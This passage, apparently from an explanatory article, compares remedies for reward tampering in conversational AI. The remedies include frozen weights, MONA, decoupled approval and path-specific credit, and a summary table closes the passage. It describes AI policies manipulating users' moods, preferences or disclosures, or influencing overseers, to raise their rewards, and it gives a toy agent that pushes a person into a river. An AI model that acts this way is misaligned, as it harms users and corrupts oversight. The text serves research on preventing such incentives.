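The paper suggests three ways to choose the default: simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or hold that part at its present value. It shows that current-reward-function optimisation uses a fixed value, as frozen weights do. Decoupled approval uses a second sample from the same policy as its default. Simulating a trusted assistant is the most principled choice, because the weights can then rise if the user would have disclosed a crisis anyway, but would stay low if only the trained policy's careful question brought out the disclosure.

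In a toy example, an agent is trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10 points. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long path and earns 1, but it takes the short path if the person falls in by accident. A chat policy should likewise respond to changes in the reward weights without trying to cause them.

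Removing the incentive doesn't remove all influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method on a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did even with random recommendations. An assistant could likewise keep upsetting people as a side effect of something else that training rewards.

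The method also needs a simulator. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't show how much of an action's effect passes through the delicate part, because nobody can observe the same conversation with and without the shift. A simulated user lets researchers run both versions, but this requires extra conversations.

Finally, developers have to decide what counts as delicate. If only the weights do, the policy can still gain by changing the user's mood in ways that raise component scores. If the user's mood does too, a reply gets no credit for comforting someone, which would defeat the purpose of an emotional-support system.

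With a good user simulator and a sensible reference assistant, path-specific credit loses the least, because it keeps both live weights and credit for planning. Without them, same-history comparison with a careful forecast of usefulness is more practical. The remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Premise it breaks | Path that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights frozen at the first message | Weights respond to the policy's text | Changing the user to raise component scores | Misses needs disclosed later |
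| Weights from user text only | The gate reads the policy's text | Changing what the user writes | Loses the context of short answers |
| Frozen weights, but safety can rise | Weights respond to the policy's text, except for safety | False alarms, or discouraging disclosures | One mistake lasts for the whole conversation |
| Same-history comparison | Early replies get later rewards | Exploits within one reply, and accidental drift | No credit for planning |
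| MONA | Early replies get later rewards | Exploits within one reply, and influencing the overseer | Depends on good forecasts and loses strategies the overseer doesn't recognise |
| Centring scores at each history | The policy scores unevenly across components | Exploits within one reply, and accidental drift | No credit for planning |
| Current-weight credit | Early replies get later rewards under shifted weights | Keeping the present weights in place | Undervalues newly discovered needs |
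| Decoupled approval | Early replies get later rewards | Average weight shifts that favour some replies | Overseers must grade replies that nobody received |
| Path-specific credit | Early replies get later rewards under shifted weights | Side effects, and changing the user to raise component scores | Needs a simulator and a reference assistant |
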